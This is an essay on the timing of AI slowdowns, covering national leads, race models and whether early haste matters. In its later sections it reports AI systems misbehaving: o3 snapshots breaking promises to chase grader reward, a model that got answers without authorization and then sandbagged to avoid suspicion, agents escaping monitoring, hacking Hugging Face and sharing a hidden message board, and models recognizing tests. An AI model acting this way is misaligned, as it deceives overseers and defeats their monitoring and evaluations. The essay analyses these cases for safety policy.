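An increase that large would easily reverse Gan's ranking, since a twofold increase is enough to make a month at half capability as good as the first. His own rate, 8.3 percent a month from the start, is close to Bostrom's windfall. In effect, Gan assumes that the windfall has already begun when the Automated Coder arrives and continues at the same rate throughout. Neither Gan nor Bostrom has measured the windfall.

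They also disagree about the danger of holding a powerful system back. In most versions of Bostrom's model, an AGI poses no danger until its launch, but he also considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is possible, which shortens the best pause. In Gan's scenario, the strongest model carries a state hazard of about 0.6 a month, even after all the safety research done on the way. A month's wait then carries a 40 to 45 percent chance of catastrophe, and no plausible windfall could make up for that risk.

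A late pause needs good containment as well as productive research. Supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, so it seems optimistic to assume that models pose no danger before launch, although the incident doesn't prove that containment will fail with stronger models.

Bostrom's phases also don't match the two periods in the comparison claim. He doesn't define AGI precisely, but a system with the powers he describes would probably arrive near the end of the critical period or after it. His first phase would then include both the years before the Automated Coder and most of the critical period. In many of his scenarios, he would therefore hurry through the stage when AI does the research as well, which matters to anyone citing him in favor of slowing down at that stage.

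### Whether stronger AI makes safety research more productive

The AI Futures Project argues for slowing down late, when going too fast is more dangerous and developers have smarter AIs that can help with alignment and governance. It criticizes rules that fix the share of compute available for capability research because most of the delay they add comes at fairly low capability levels.

In Gan's model, greater danger late in development isn't enough to make a month of delay worth more then, because early research can reduce that danger. Help from smarter AI matters more. In Gan's scenario, extra compute for safety has diminishing returns, and moving all compute to safety speeds up learning only 2.7 times. If AI help works the same way as extra compute, the company would need nine times as much safety effort to double its productivity, which is a modest increase for a company with millions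 of AI researchers.

During a pause, capability research stops and the AI researchers can all work on safety. If a company continues at full speed, AI could speed up capability research as much as safety research, which is a reason to doubt that AI help will keep the company safe.

A stronger objection is that extra research may not reduce the danger further, since people would still have to decide whether to trust the results, and misaligned AIs might sabotage the work. The most capable AIs would be the hardest to check, so their contribution to safety could level off or even shrink long before their abilities stop growing.

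Stronger models are also more useful to study, which is a reason to wait even if researchers don't trust them as assistants. Some problems may appear only in systems that can plan for months or recognize when researchers are testing them. Researchers can use earlier models to prepare for such problems, but not to confirm that their solutions work. In Gan's terms, this is mostly a reason to expect early knowledge to lose value.

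It is unclear how much of this benefit is still to come. Gan notes Amodei's argument that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, delay is worth more now than it was then, and it could be worth even more later. The most useful time for a long pause may be when AI can do much of the safety research but is not yet dangerous enough to make waiting a serious risk. There will be such a time only if AI becomes able to do that research before it becomes that dangerous.

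Some staff at the AI Futures Project think aggressive pacing now would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. The project notes that intervening earlier mostly adds time before the Automated Coder and adds less time after it, so its value depends on which capability levels carry the most risk. It also sees an advantage in spending time at lower levels, because the models that competitors could steal or copy are less capable.

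### What researchers would have to measure

The most useful number would be the fraction of catastrophic danger that a month of safety research removes at each level of AI capability. Researchers can't measure that danger directly, but they could plant known flaws in a set of models, give similar teams a month to find and fix them, and provide each team with AI assistants of a different strength. If teams with this year's assistants fixed twice as many flaws as teams with last year's, that would be some evidence that the fraction rises with capability, as the case for late delay assumes.

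Researchers could also test how far the results carry over by applying safety methods from 2024, unchanged, to the models of 2025 and 2026 and measuring how much of the original improvement remains. If most of it remained, early research would look more valuable. If it disappeared after two generations, companies would have less reason to expect a year of research at the Automated Coder stage to protect them at the end of the critical period.

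Both experiments would probably make safety research look better than it is. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a method could carry over between today's models but fail on a model that resists it. Companies could reduce the first problem by replacing planted flaws with real ones that their staff had missed, if they were willing to share them.

Developers would also need to know how dangerous it is to keep a strong model running while they study it. Records of models' attempts to escape monitoring or gain unauthorized access would help, especially if companies compared the same models in normal use and in isolation. If isolation stopped nearly all such attempts, a late pause would be much safer than Gan assumes.

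Time can also be valuable because people can use it to learn how dangerous a system is. Bostrom models this by adding imperfect safety tests and letting developers launch sooner or later depending on the results. In his five-year example, if developers start out unsure how dangerous the system is, the tests extend the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. This benefit depends on developers being willing to wait when a system keeps failing the tests.

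## Whether slowing down now uses up the chance to slow down later

Developers can wait for a system to pass its safety tests only if they have time to spare. If a company is six months ahead of its closest rival and pauses for four months today, it seems to have only two months left for the critical period. On this view, every pause uses up part of the lead, so anyone who thinks restraint is most valuable late in development should save the lead until then.

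Stein-Perlman argued in *Slowing AI* (2023) that slowing down now can use up the chance to slow down later. If leading companies can choose when to spend their lead on slowing down, he wrote, "burning it now prevents them from burning it later". But he thought this was a fairly special case. He answered "Largely it doesn't" to the general question of whether buying time now means having less of it later. He thought a policy that slowed dangerous AI today would mostly make similar policies more likely in the future.

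Restraint that slows the leaders more than everyone else shrinks their lead. A temporary ban on training runs above a fixed size would do this, because smaller companies could keep growing until they reached the limit. Making compute more expensive would slow all companies about equally, and stopping ideas from spreading would slow the followers most. Stein-Perlman therefore advised people to slow AI in ways that preserve leads. He conceded that it isn't obvious how much of their lead the leaders would lose under a simple mandatory pause on large training runs.

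### How large the American lead is

Arguments about saving a lead usually concern America's lead over China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, put DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. In November Dan Wang's Freedom Frequency essay *America and China* put the lead at six to nine months. These figures are close to the AI Futures Project's four to eight months.

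Other measures make the lead look much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that in July Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot, "all but erased" the American lead. It had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see).

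But the same model did badly at hacking. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent overall in a British and American government assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. One of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave models a known software vulnerability and measured how often they turned it into a working attack. So in a single month the American lead was roughly zero at one skill and very large at another. AI research is the skill that matters most for the critical period, and none of these comparisons measures it directly.

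Converting scores into months is also hard. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. The estimated lead therefore depends on whether the Chinese model is compared with the next stronger American model or the next weaker one. Fitting smooth lines to both countries' scores avoids this problem, but the estimate then depends on the lines. All these estimates use models that outsiders can test. If American companies' unreleased models are as far ahead of their public ones as insiders say, the real lead could be longer, unless the same is true of Chinese companies.

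It isn't clear which way the gap is moving either. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted a China specialist who called it "narrow and fragile". Two months later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it might grow to as much as nine months, partly because of American export controls on chips. I would use six or seven months as a working figure, but I wouldn't be surprised if it were off by three months.

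### How copying changes the sum

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Treating the American lead as a simple stock of time can't explain this estimate, because if China were six months behind and advancing without copying, it would catch up in six months. But part of its progress comes from copying, so it would advance more slowly once American companies stopped producing new work to copy.

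One method is *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes Chinese companies opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. They also use American models as research tools.

An invented example shows what copying does to the lead. Suppose the leader makes one month of progress per month and the rival is six months behind. The rival's speed depends on the gap:

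rival's speed = 0.2 + 0.8 × (gap ÷ 6)

Without copying, the rival would progress at only a fifth of the leader's speed. Copying lets it match the leader's speed when it is six months behind, but it slows down as the gap closes. If the leader stops for good, the rival catches up after about 12 months, which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate.

Suppose the leader stops for three months and then goes back to full speed. By then the gap has fallen to 3.5 months, so the rival is moving at only two thirds of the leader's speed, and the gap starts to widen. A year later it is back to 5.5 months. The table compares this case with one where the rival doesn't copy and is as fast as the leader. It shows how long the leader could stop at each date before the rival caught up.

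| Type of rival | Before the pause | Just after a three-month pause | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally fast without copying | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Relies mostly on copying | 12 months | 9 months | 11.5 months | Almost 12 months |

The stock picture is right if the rival is equally fast, and the three months of lead are permanently lost. If the rival relies on copying, the lead recovers, so a pause well before the critical period barely reduces the lead at the start of that period. A pause just before the period reduces the lead by the full three months in both cases.

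Epoch AI's figures fit either row. The gap has stayed between four and 14 months for years, as we would expect if the follower copies the leader, but also if two independent rivals move at the same speed. The best reason to favor the second row is that China has far fewer chips. Wang puts American compute at about seven times China's. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. If compute alone set the gap, the gap ought to be longer than seven months, and copying would explain why it isn't.

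Anthropic similarly estimates that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by ending distillation and closing the routes by which Chinese companies still get American chips. Some companies smuggle chips, and others rent them in data centers abroad, which export law doesn't cover because it applies to sales and not to remote use. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so this isn't a neutral estimate. Still, it suggests that distillation and access to American chips together cut the American lead by at least half.

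Most safety rules would shorten the lead very little by comparison. Alexander thinks the rules that American safety advocates were proposing in 2025 would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. By his conversion from compute to time, that would shorten the lead by three to six days. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about twofold, which would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. The conversion is rough, but an error in it wouldn't change which policy shortens the lead more. A government trying to protect its lead would therefore do more by blocking the chip sales than by rejecting the safety rules.

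### Theft and security

A thief who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, has the whole model. The victim's lead then falls to almost nothing, at least until it builds something better. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from secure against a determined foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might have it almost immediately afterwards.

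If a company holds back its models while it works quickly on security, its most valuable models will be harder to steal by the time they arrive. The AI Futures Project thinks America might then have a larger lead when AI becomes superhuman than if it had never slowed down.

Whether slowing down now leaves less time to slow down later depends on when the leader does it. In the example with copying, the leader could stop for 12 months before the rival drew level. If there is a 20 percent chance that the rival steals the leader's best model just before the critical period, the average time the leader could stop falls to 9.6 months. Suppose a three-month pause gives the leader time to halve that chance. Pausing a year before the critical period would raise the average to 10.4 months, but pausing just before it would lower the average to 8.1 months, because the lead wouldn't have time to recover.

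The gain comes from the security work, so a company that slows its research without improving its security doesn't benefit. But a company could do this work without pausing. Pausing adds to the gain only if the work takes a certain amount of calendar time and the dangerous models would otherwise arrive before it is finished.

### Idle chips and stored-up progress

The AI Futures Project compares the unused chips that build up during a pause to dry tinder.

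In another invented example, the critical period would take 12 months without a pause, compute doubles every six months, and progress is proportional to compute. A company that pauses for six months just before the critical period starts it with twice as much compute and finishes it in about eight months. The pause delays the end of the period by only two months and shortens the period itself by four. Someone who values time during the critical period most would be worse off for the pause, even if the rival made no progress throughout.

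Progress can accumulate in other ways. The AI Futures Project notes that companies forbidden to train new models could still produce training data for later and find cheaper ways to run their existing models. Renting out the idle chips wouldn't remove the problem, since a company could move them back to research afterwards.

The problem grows with the length of the pause. An American pause can last about a year at most if China doesn't join, whereas an agreement between the two countries could last for decades and leave an enormous stock of unused compute if it broke down. Two possible remedies rest on the idea that an early pause keeps its value only if someone also controls what happens later. The project's AI 2040 plan proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's compute in case the agreement breaks down. A less drastic remedy is to limit how fast companies may advance when they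 resume.

Idle chips also affect the lead, because America has more of them. If both countries stopped for a while, American companies could restart faster and recover their lead, but the same chips would also shorten the critical period. A government that counts the recovery as a benefit of pausing early must also count the shorter period as a drawback.

### Leads between companies and leads between countries

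A company's lead over its American competitors is harder to rebuild after a pause than the national lead is. The top American companies are close together and have comparable chips. If one of them stops for three months, the others will probably pass it, and it has no lasting advantage that would help it regain its position. It may also lose customers and the revenue it needs for its next model.

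The two kinds of lead also respond differently to the same decision:

| Who slows down | The company's lead over American competitors | The American lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Shrinks by up to a month for every month of pause | Barely changes if another American company is close behind |
| All American companies | Stays about the same | Shrinks, but may recover later |
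| American and Chinese companies | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |

A company that slows down alone therefore loses ground to all its competitors and hardly affects when anyone reaches the critical period. If it can get its two closest competitors to slow down too, it keeps its place among them. This is one reason a company's leaders might refuse to pause but sincerely want a law requiring them to.

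Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier companies with dozens in China that take turns near the top. Another company would soon replace any Chinese company that fell behind or slowed down, so an American company can't protect the national lead by watching one rival. For the same reason, private promises between companies would be a weak basis for slowing down on both sides, and the Chinese government would have to take part.

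Companies that publish their models' weights also limit how far ahead anyone can get, because a newcomer with enough chips can start from those models. The best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. However, Anthropic observes that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models closed.

### Whether rivals race harder as the prize gets nearer

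Saving a lead is less attractive if rivals become more reckless near the end, because the leader may be afraid to use the lead to slow down. The simplest reason to expect recklessness is the prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore better for each country whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

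Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view. They argue that racing would be dangerous even for the winner, and that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race too. Racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) calculates how much safety a leader would give up under pressure. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

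When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety is

s = lead ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. Take a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, so that the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the second team would have to go just below 0.3, which would give it a 30 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 60 percent chance of something worth 0.5. Both are worth 0.3, so it has no reason to cut its safety and overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by doing so.

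The chance of disaster in this example is 40 percent. If the leader had already used up half its lead, its safety would fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would rise to 70 percent. This is the strongest formal support for saving a lead. But any lead beyond the enmity, e, adds no safety, because the leader is already as safe as it can be. A team with a lead of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.5 could let its lead shrink to 0.5 without becoming less safe. Reducing enmity has the same effect on safety as increasing the lead.

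In this model, more information often raises the chance of disaster, because a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut corners on safety. With two bitterly opposed teams (e = 1) and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 67 percent if both teams know both.

The model's main limitation is that each team decides only once, so no team can slow down, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't. The model also doesn't represent the passage of time, so it can show that a small lead at the finish is dangerous, but not whether teams speed up as they get close to the finish.

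### When two firms can watch each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can at any time change how fast they advance their capabilities. Their top speed is 1, and safety knowledge advances at a slower fixed speed g. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

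The firms can both race, or both pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. Which of these is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its own plan, depends on the hazard of racing:

| Hazard of racing | What the firms can settle into | Example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing | Below 0.5 |
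| Between the two thresholds | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing | Above 1 |

The lower threshold is the extra profit growth that the firms get if they race together instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, each prefers the race. The upper threshold is what a firm gives up if it slows down while the other races. When the hazard is larger than that, slowing down is worthwhile even alone, at least for a while. (If the hazard rises as AI gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a single equivalent rate.)

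In the middle range, whether restraint succeeds depends on how the rival responds. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both are better off and the danger never arises. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to make a profit-maximizing firm refuse to slow down.

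In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, and the two firms pace themselves only after that, so the leader has to use up its lead to reach joint restraint. Anthropic argues nearly the reverse about countries, saying that America's prospects of working with China on safety are best when America is far ahead. Both could be right, since the firms in the model differ only in their starting positions, while America has many more chips than China and could use them in bargaining.

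The leader also waits only if safety knowledge isn't too far behind AI. When the gap is large, waiting means a long period of danger and lost growth, so the leader prefers to keep racing. A firm that put off slowing down could therefore reach a point where it would no longer choose to slow down.

A higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain, so rising danger in the critical period might slow the race. But faster progress makes pacing harder. If firms and safety research both became ten times faster, the extra profit growth from racing would also be ten times larger, and the monthly hazard would have to rise tenfold to keep the firms' incentives the same. It would have to rise even more if safety research sped up less than the firms did. So in the model, rivals don't necessarily race harder near the end, but they do if the rewards of racing grow faster than the danger.

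Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm's new models stay hidden for six months, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that cheats can gain three months of progress before its rival notices. In the middle range, joint pacing survives a short delay in detection but can fail if the delay is long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing internal progress sooner.

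This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge of rivals increases the danger. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. A firm that decides only once has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close, but a firm that can keep adjusting has a reason to keep pacing if it knows its rival still is. AI companies make many decisions over several years, so the second case seems closer to reality, except perhaps just before a model that would decide the race.

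Fudenberg and Koh's firms never reach such a model, because their race has no finish line. They also can't copy each other, and slowing down doesn't speed up safety research. The firms care only about lost profits. If they also cared about the harm a disaster would do to others, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### How people behave in a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on people. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points.

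A setback wiped out a winner's earnings from the whole task. A player who always chose Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game, and a player who chose it half the time had half that chance.

The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. When a player was level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds that they would choose Unsafe next nearly doubled if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

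The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. The effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and wasn't significant in another. It also depended on what the player had just done. Being further ahead didn't make players more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, and it may have made them slightly less careful.

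Neither prediction that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance came true. Players chose no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The findings about opponents and position came from later exploration of the data, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Each player's risk also affected only that player, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect the rival and everyone else.

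The game could end after any round from the fifth onwards, so it doesn't show what people do when they know the end is near. Its most useful result is how players responded to their opponents. If companies behave in the same way, others would copy a visible cut in safety at one of them, and might copy a visible slowdown too. Slowing down now would then be partly a way to encourage rivals to slow down later, an effect that is missed when slowing down is treated as a stock that gets used up.

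### When to save a lead

Whether to pause now depends on how much later pause time that would use up, and how much more valuable the later time is. If a month of pause today removes half a month of possible pause in the critical period, saving the month is better only if pause time in that period is more than twice as valuable as pause time today. The table applies this comparison to the earlier examples, leaving aside theft and idle chips.

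| Who pauses, and when | Later pause lost for each month paused today | How much more a late month must be worth to justify saving |
|---|---|---|
| One company, against equally fast competitors | 1 month | Any amount more |
| America, just before the critical period | 1 month | Any amount more |
| America, a year before, with China relying on copying | About 5 days | About 6 times |
| America, two years before, with China relying on copying | About 1 day | About 30 times |
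| All serious rivals together | None | Saving gains nothing |

On Bostrom's assumptions, safety research reduces risk 11 to 23 times as fast just after AGI arrives as before it. Taken at face value, that ratio would justify saving a month of slowdown that America might otherwise use one year before the critical period, but not one it might use two years before. On Gan's assumptions, the late month is often worth less than the early one, and saving would not be justified in any row of the table.

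These ratios assume that the leader will use the months it saves. If there is only an even chance of that, a late month has to be worth twice as much as the table indicates. A company might not recognize the critical period until well into it, or its investors might not let it stop. In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches the critical moment with a two-month lead and uses none of it to stop. There are also political reasons to start slowing down early.

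Saving a lead for later makes most sense for a single company with a small lead, good security and competitors that wouldn't follow its example. It can do little by pausing alone today, but a pause of a few weeks later on might let it fix a dangerous model. To make the plan credible, it could commit in advance to pausing if tests give particular results, and let outsiders check those results. Without something like that, a company that is saving its lead is hard to distinguish from one that is racing.

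A country more often gains nothing by trying to save its lead for later. A lead that a foreign government can steal won't be available later, and one that recovers within a year or two doesn't need protecting from an early pause. America has a good reason to avoid pausing alone only if the critical period is close, its models are secure, and China would neither slow down in response nor agree to a joint limit. The critical period may already be close enough, if it is as near as many forecasters now think. But America's models aren't secure, and improving their security would do more to protect the lead than a few extra months of development at full speed.

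## Why haste before the critical period may matter as much

A plan to slow down late in development works only if someone does slow down then, and if earlier mistakes haven't made the job much harder. Critics doubt both conditions, arguing that companies will carry today's methods and habits into the critical period, that nobody may notice when it starts, that stopping will be harder once AI is worth far more money, and that governments and companies need practice at slowing down. If they are right, a month of haste in 2026 could do about as much harm as a month of haste later, even if nearly all the danger comes later.

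### Methods and habits that carry over

A company will enter the critical period with whatever training methods, monitoring and security it already has. If the period lasts a year and a half, there may be no time to replace them. Faults that grow with more training are especially worrying, because companies will train their models much more before the period begins.

One of these faults may be aiming for a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work in reinforcement learning. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model with this aim behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intended, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a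 model on invented documents, which taught one copy that the grader rewarded one style of code while users preferred another, and taught the other copy the reverse. If both copies write in the style the grader supposedly rewards, the model is probably aiming for a high score.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that aimed purely at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than early ones, though the trend was stronger in some tests. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run, so training hadn't just made it more responsive to authority in general.

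Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

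The late snapshot could be very honest, but mostly when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded. In a cruder example, a late snapshot answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of text showed that a grader rewarded even ones.

These results come from one training run without safety training, so they don't show how often the released o3 broke promises. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that the usual safety training is enough, because a model that aims for approval can also learn what the safety graders reward. The behavior isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

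In the critical period, companies hope to have AI do much of the safety research. An AI that seeks approval would produce research that looks right to the people checking it, whether or not it is right.

It's hard to blame competition for the fault itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that every frontier company is scaling up reinforcement learning. A race would produce that pattern, but so would a method that works well, because a company with no rivals would also want more capable models and would probably train them the same way.

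Competition could make the fault worse, though. Redwood Research, a safety organization, trained an open model to cheat on tests. The cheating model shifted its code towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the unmodified model. A second cheating model changed far less. A hurried company is more likely to train on tests with loopholes, and a model that learns to exploit them may also learn to follow the grader's preferences more. No one has shown that this happened at any company.

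The Hugging Face break-in was more a failure of monitoring. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) gives a timeline in which OpenAI's agents began to break loose in May 2026, were widely active online in June and were hacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and METR's investigation in August showed that things were much worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky is a leading opponent of building superintelligence, so the summary isn't neutral. But *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 blog post, gives a similar account. It says the agents had shared a makeshift message board for months and OpenAI discovered the board only after the break-in.

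In the critical period, agents that went unnoticed for two months might be building their successors.

A company might give agents more freedom than its monitoring can support because it is racing its rivals or, even without rivals, because it has never supervised hundreds of agents at once. Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had escaped their control, according to a letter by Senator Bernie Sanders that the post reproduces. Similar failures at three competing companies could have either cause. To tell which, investigators would need to know whether staff had asked for better monitoring and managers had delayed it to keep to a schedule.

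There are good replies to the carry-over argument. Companies can change their practices quickly after a scare, and the August post reports that OpenAI was deliberately slowing development down. Many of today's training methods will be obsolete by the critical period, and their flaws may disappear with them. It's also better for a company to discover its mistakes with weaker models, though this doesn't necessarily favor haste. If OpenAI had moved more slowly, it would have found the gap in its monitoring later, but probably at about the same level of capability and with more time to fix it before the next model.

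A thief can use a stolen training method even if the company that invented it never builds anything dangerous, as Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project. This is a reason to slow down until security improves. However, Westover concedes that companies might do better to continue until AI can help secure their systems, and then pause. That would work only if AI becomes good at defending computers before it makes the company's secrets much more valuable to steal.

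The carry-over argument is more convincing for an organization's habits than for flaws in particular models. A company can replace a model in months, but it may take years to build a staff that notices problems and has the authority to stop work.

### Recognizing the start

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project warned that by the time people agree that the Automated Coder has arrived, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones. The damage from late recognition depends on how long the critical period lasts and when most of the danger occurs. In Gan's main scenario, people could recover from noticing six months late, because the period lasts 18 months and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If the period lasted only six months, it would be over by the time people agreed that it had started.

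The signs that outsiders watch could also mislead them. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who extended the trend in release dates and got a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. But he expected companies to keep new models private by default by then, so the public might see releases stop. Hammond also noted that METR could not measure how long models can work on their own beyond about 13 hours, so one of the best-known measures of progress was already reaching its limit.

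Even if everyone recognizes the start of the critical period, they may not be able to stop in time. Westover compares late restraint to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A driver who knows exactly where the edge is should still brake earlier, because the brakes may not work as fast as expected.

The faster AI progresses, the further it advances before a government can limit it. Suppose a government takes four months to turn a decision into a working limit. AI would make four months' worth of progress in that time at today's rate, but more than three years' worth if progress were ten times faster.

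Slowing down may be easier than this suggests. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already make companies slow down with little setup time. For example, it could order them to use all their chips to serve customers, which would leave none for training. This rule would be crude, but it could stay in place while officials worked out a better one. An agreement with China would take much longer. Westover worries that a pause with no fixed date would take people by surprise and leave too little time to negotiate.

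Another reply is that the pause should depend on measured danger. Governments would agree on tests now, set limits with some room for error, and require companies to stop when a model crossed them. Safety researchers would spend the pause working with stronger models than they have today. More people would probably support such a rule, because nobody would have to give up anything they already do. If AI proved safer than expected, the pause would come later or not at all, so society would lose less.

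Westover mainly objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment, under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and might approve dangerous models. The rule would also give companies a reason to avoid tests in which a model might behave badly.

The results on pleasing graders strengthen this objection. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that works for approval may score well on safety tests without being safe. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 identified a choice between a grader and a user as a test and submitted the code the user would prefer. A pause triggered by bad test results might never start if models learn to pass the tests without being safe.

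Limits based on capability avoid part of this problem, because a model can fake good behavior during a test but can't complete a difficult research task unless it is able to. It could still fail the task on purpose, and a company might train it to. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect such training, for instance by giving the model extra practice at the task and seeing whether its score jumped. However, capability limits would sometimes stop a model that was capable but safe.

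### Whether stopping gets harder

AI that could do most expert work would be worth far more than today's AI, so companies, investors and customers would have more to lose from a pause and would lobby harder against it. A pause would also be harder to enforce. If advancing AI now takes a large team of specialists but later takes one person with a good model, secret research will be much harder for inspectors to detect. And if AI has already transformed the economy by then, plans made in 2026 may no longer apply.

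People have sometimes slowed technologies despite their economic value. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering among those slowed because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, researchers who combined DNA from different organisms organized a moratorium on their own work and then agreed on rules for resuming it.

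This list suggests that people could stop AI in 2026 despite the money involved, but also that they could stop it later, so it can support either side. The DNA researchers stopped when their field was young and they had few commercial interests to overcome, which favors acting early. But nuclear energy was already a large industry when opposition slowed it.

Public alarm may also make stopping easier over time. Grace wrote in 2022 that people worried about AI mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. By July 2026, according to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies were asking the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. In September, several AI chief executives began calling for a slowdown after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned, as TechRadar reported in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. ABC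 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described growing concern that AI could evade human control, along with a split in the industry over what to do. Mass unemployment could create much more pressure to stop than these concerns have.

Support for restraint has so far grown while AI has become more valuable, but most of that support is for preparing to slow down, and investment has grown too. Alarm has risen after incidents that people survived and heard about, but if companies keep their best models internal, the public may learn about the next incident late. Politicians might need more time to respond to alarm than a short critical period allows.

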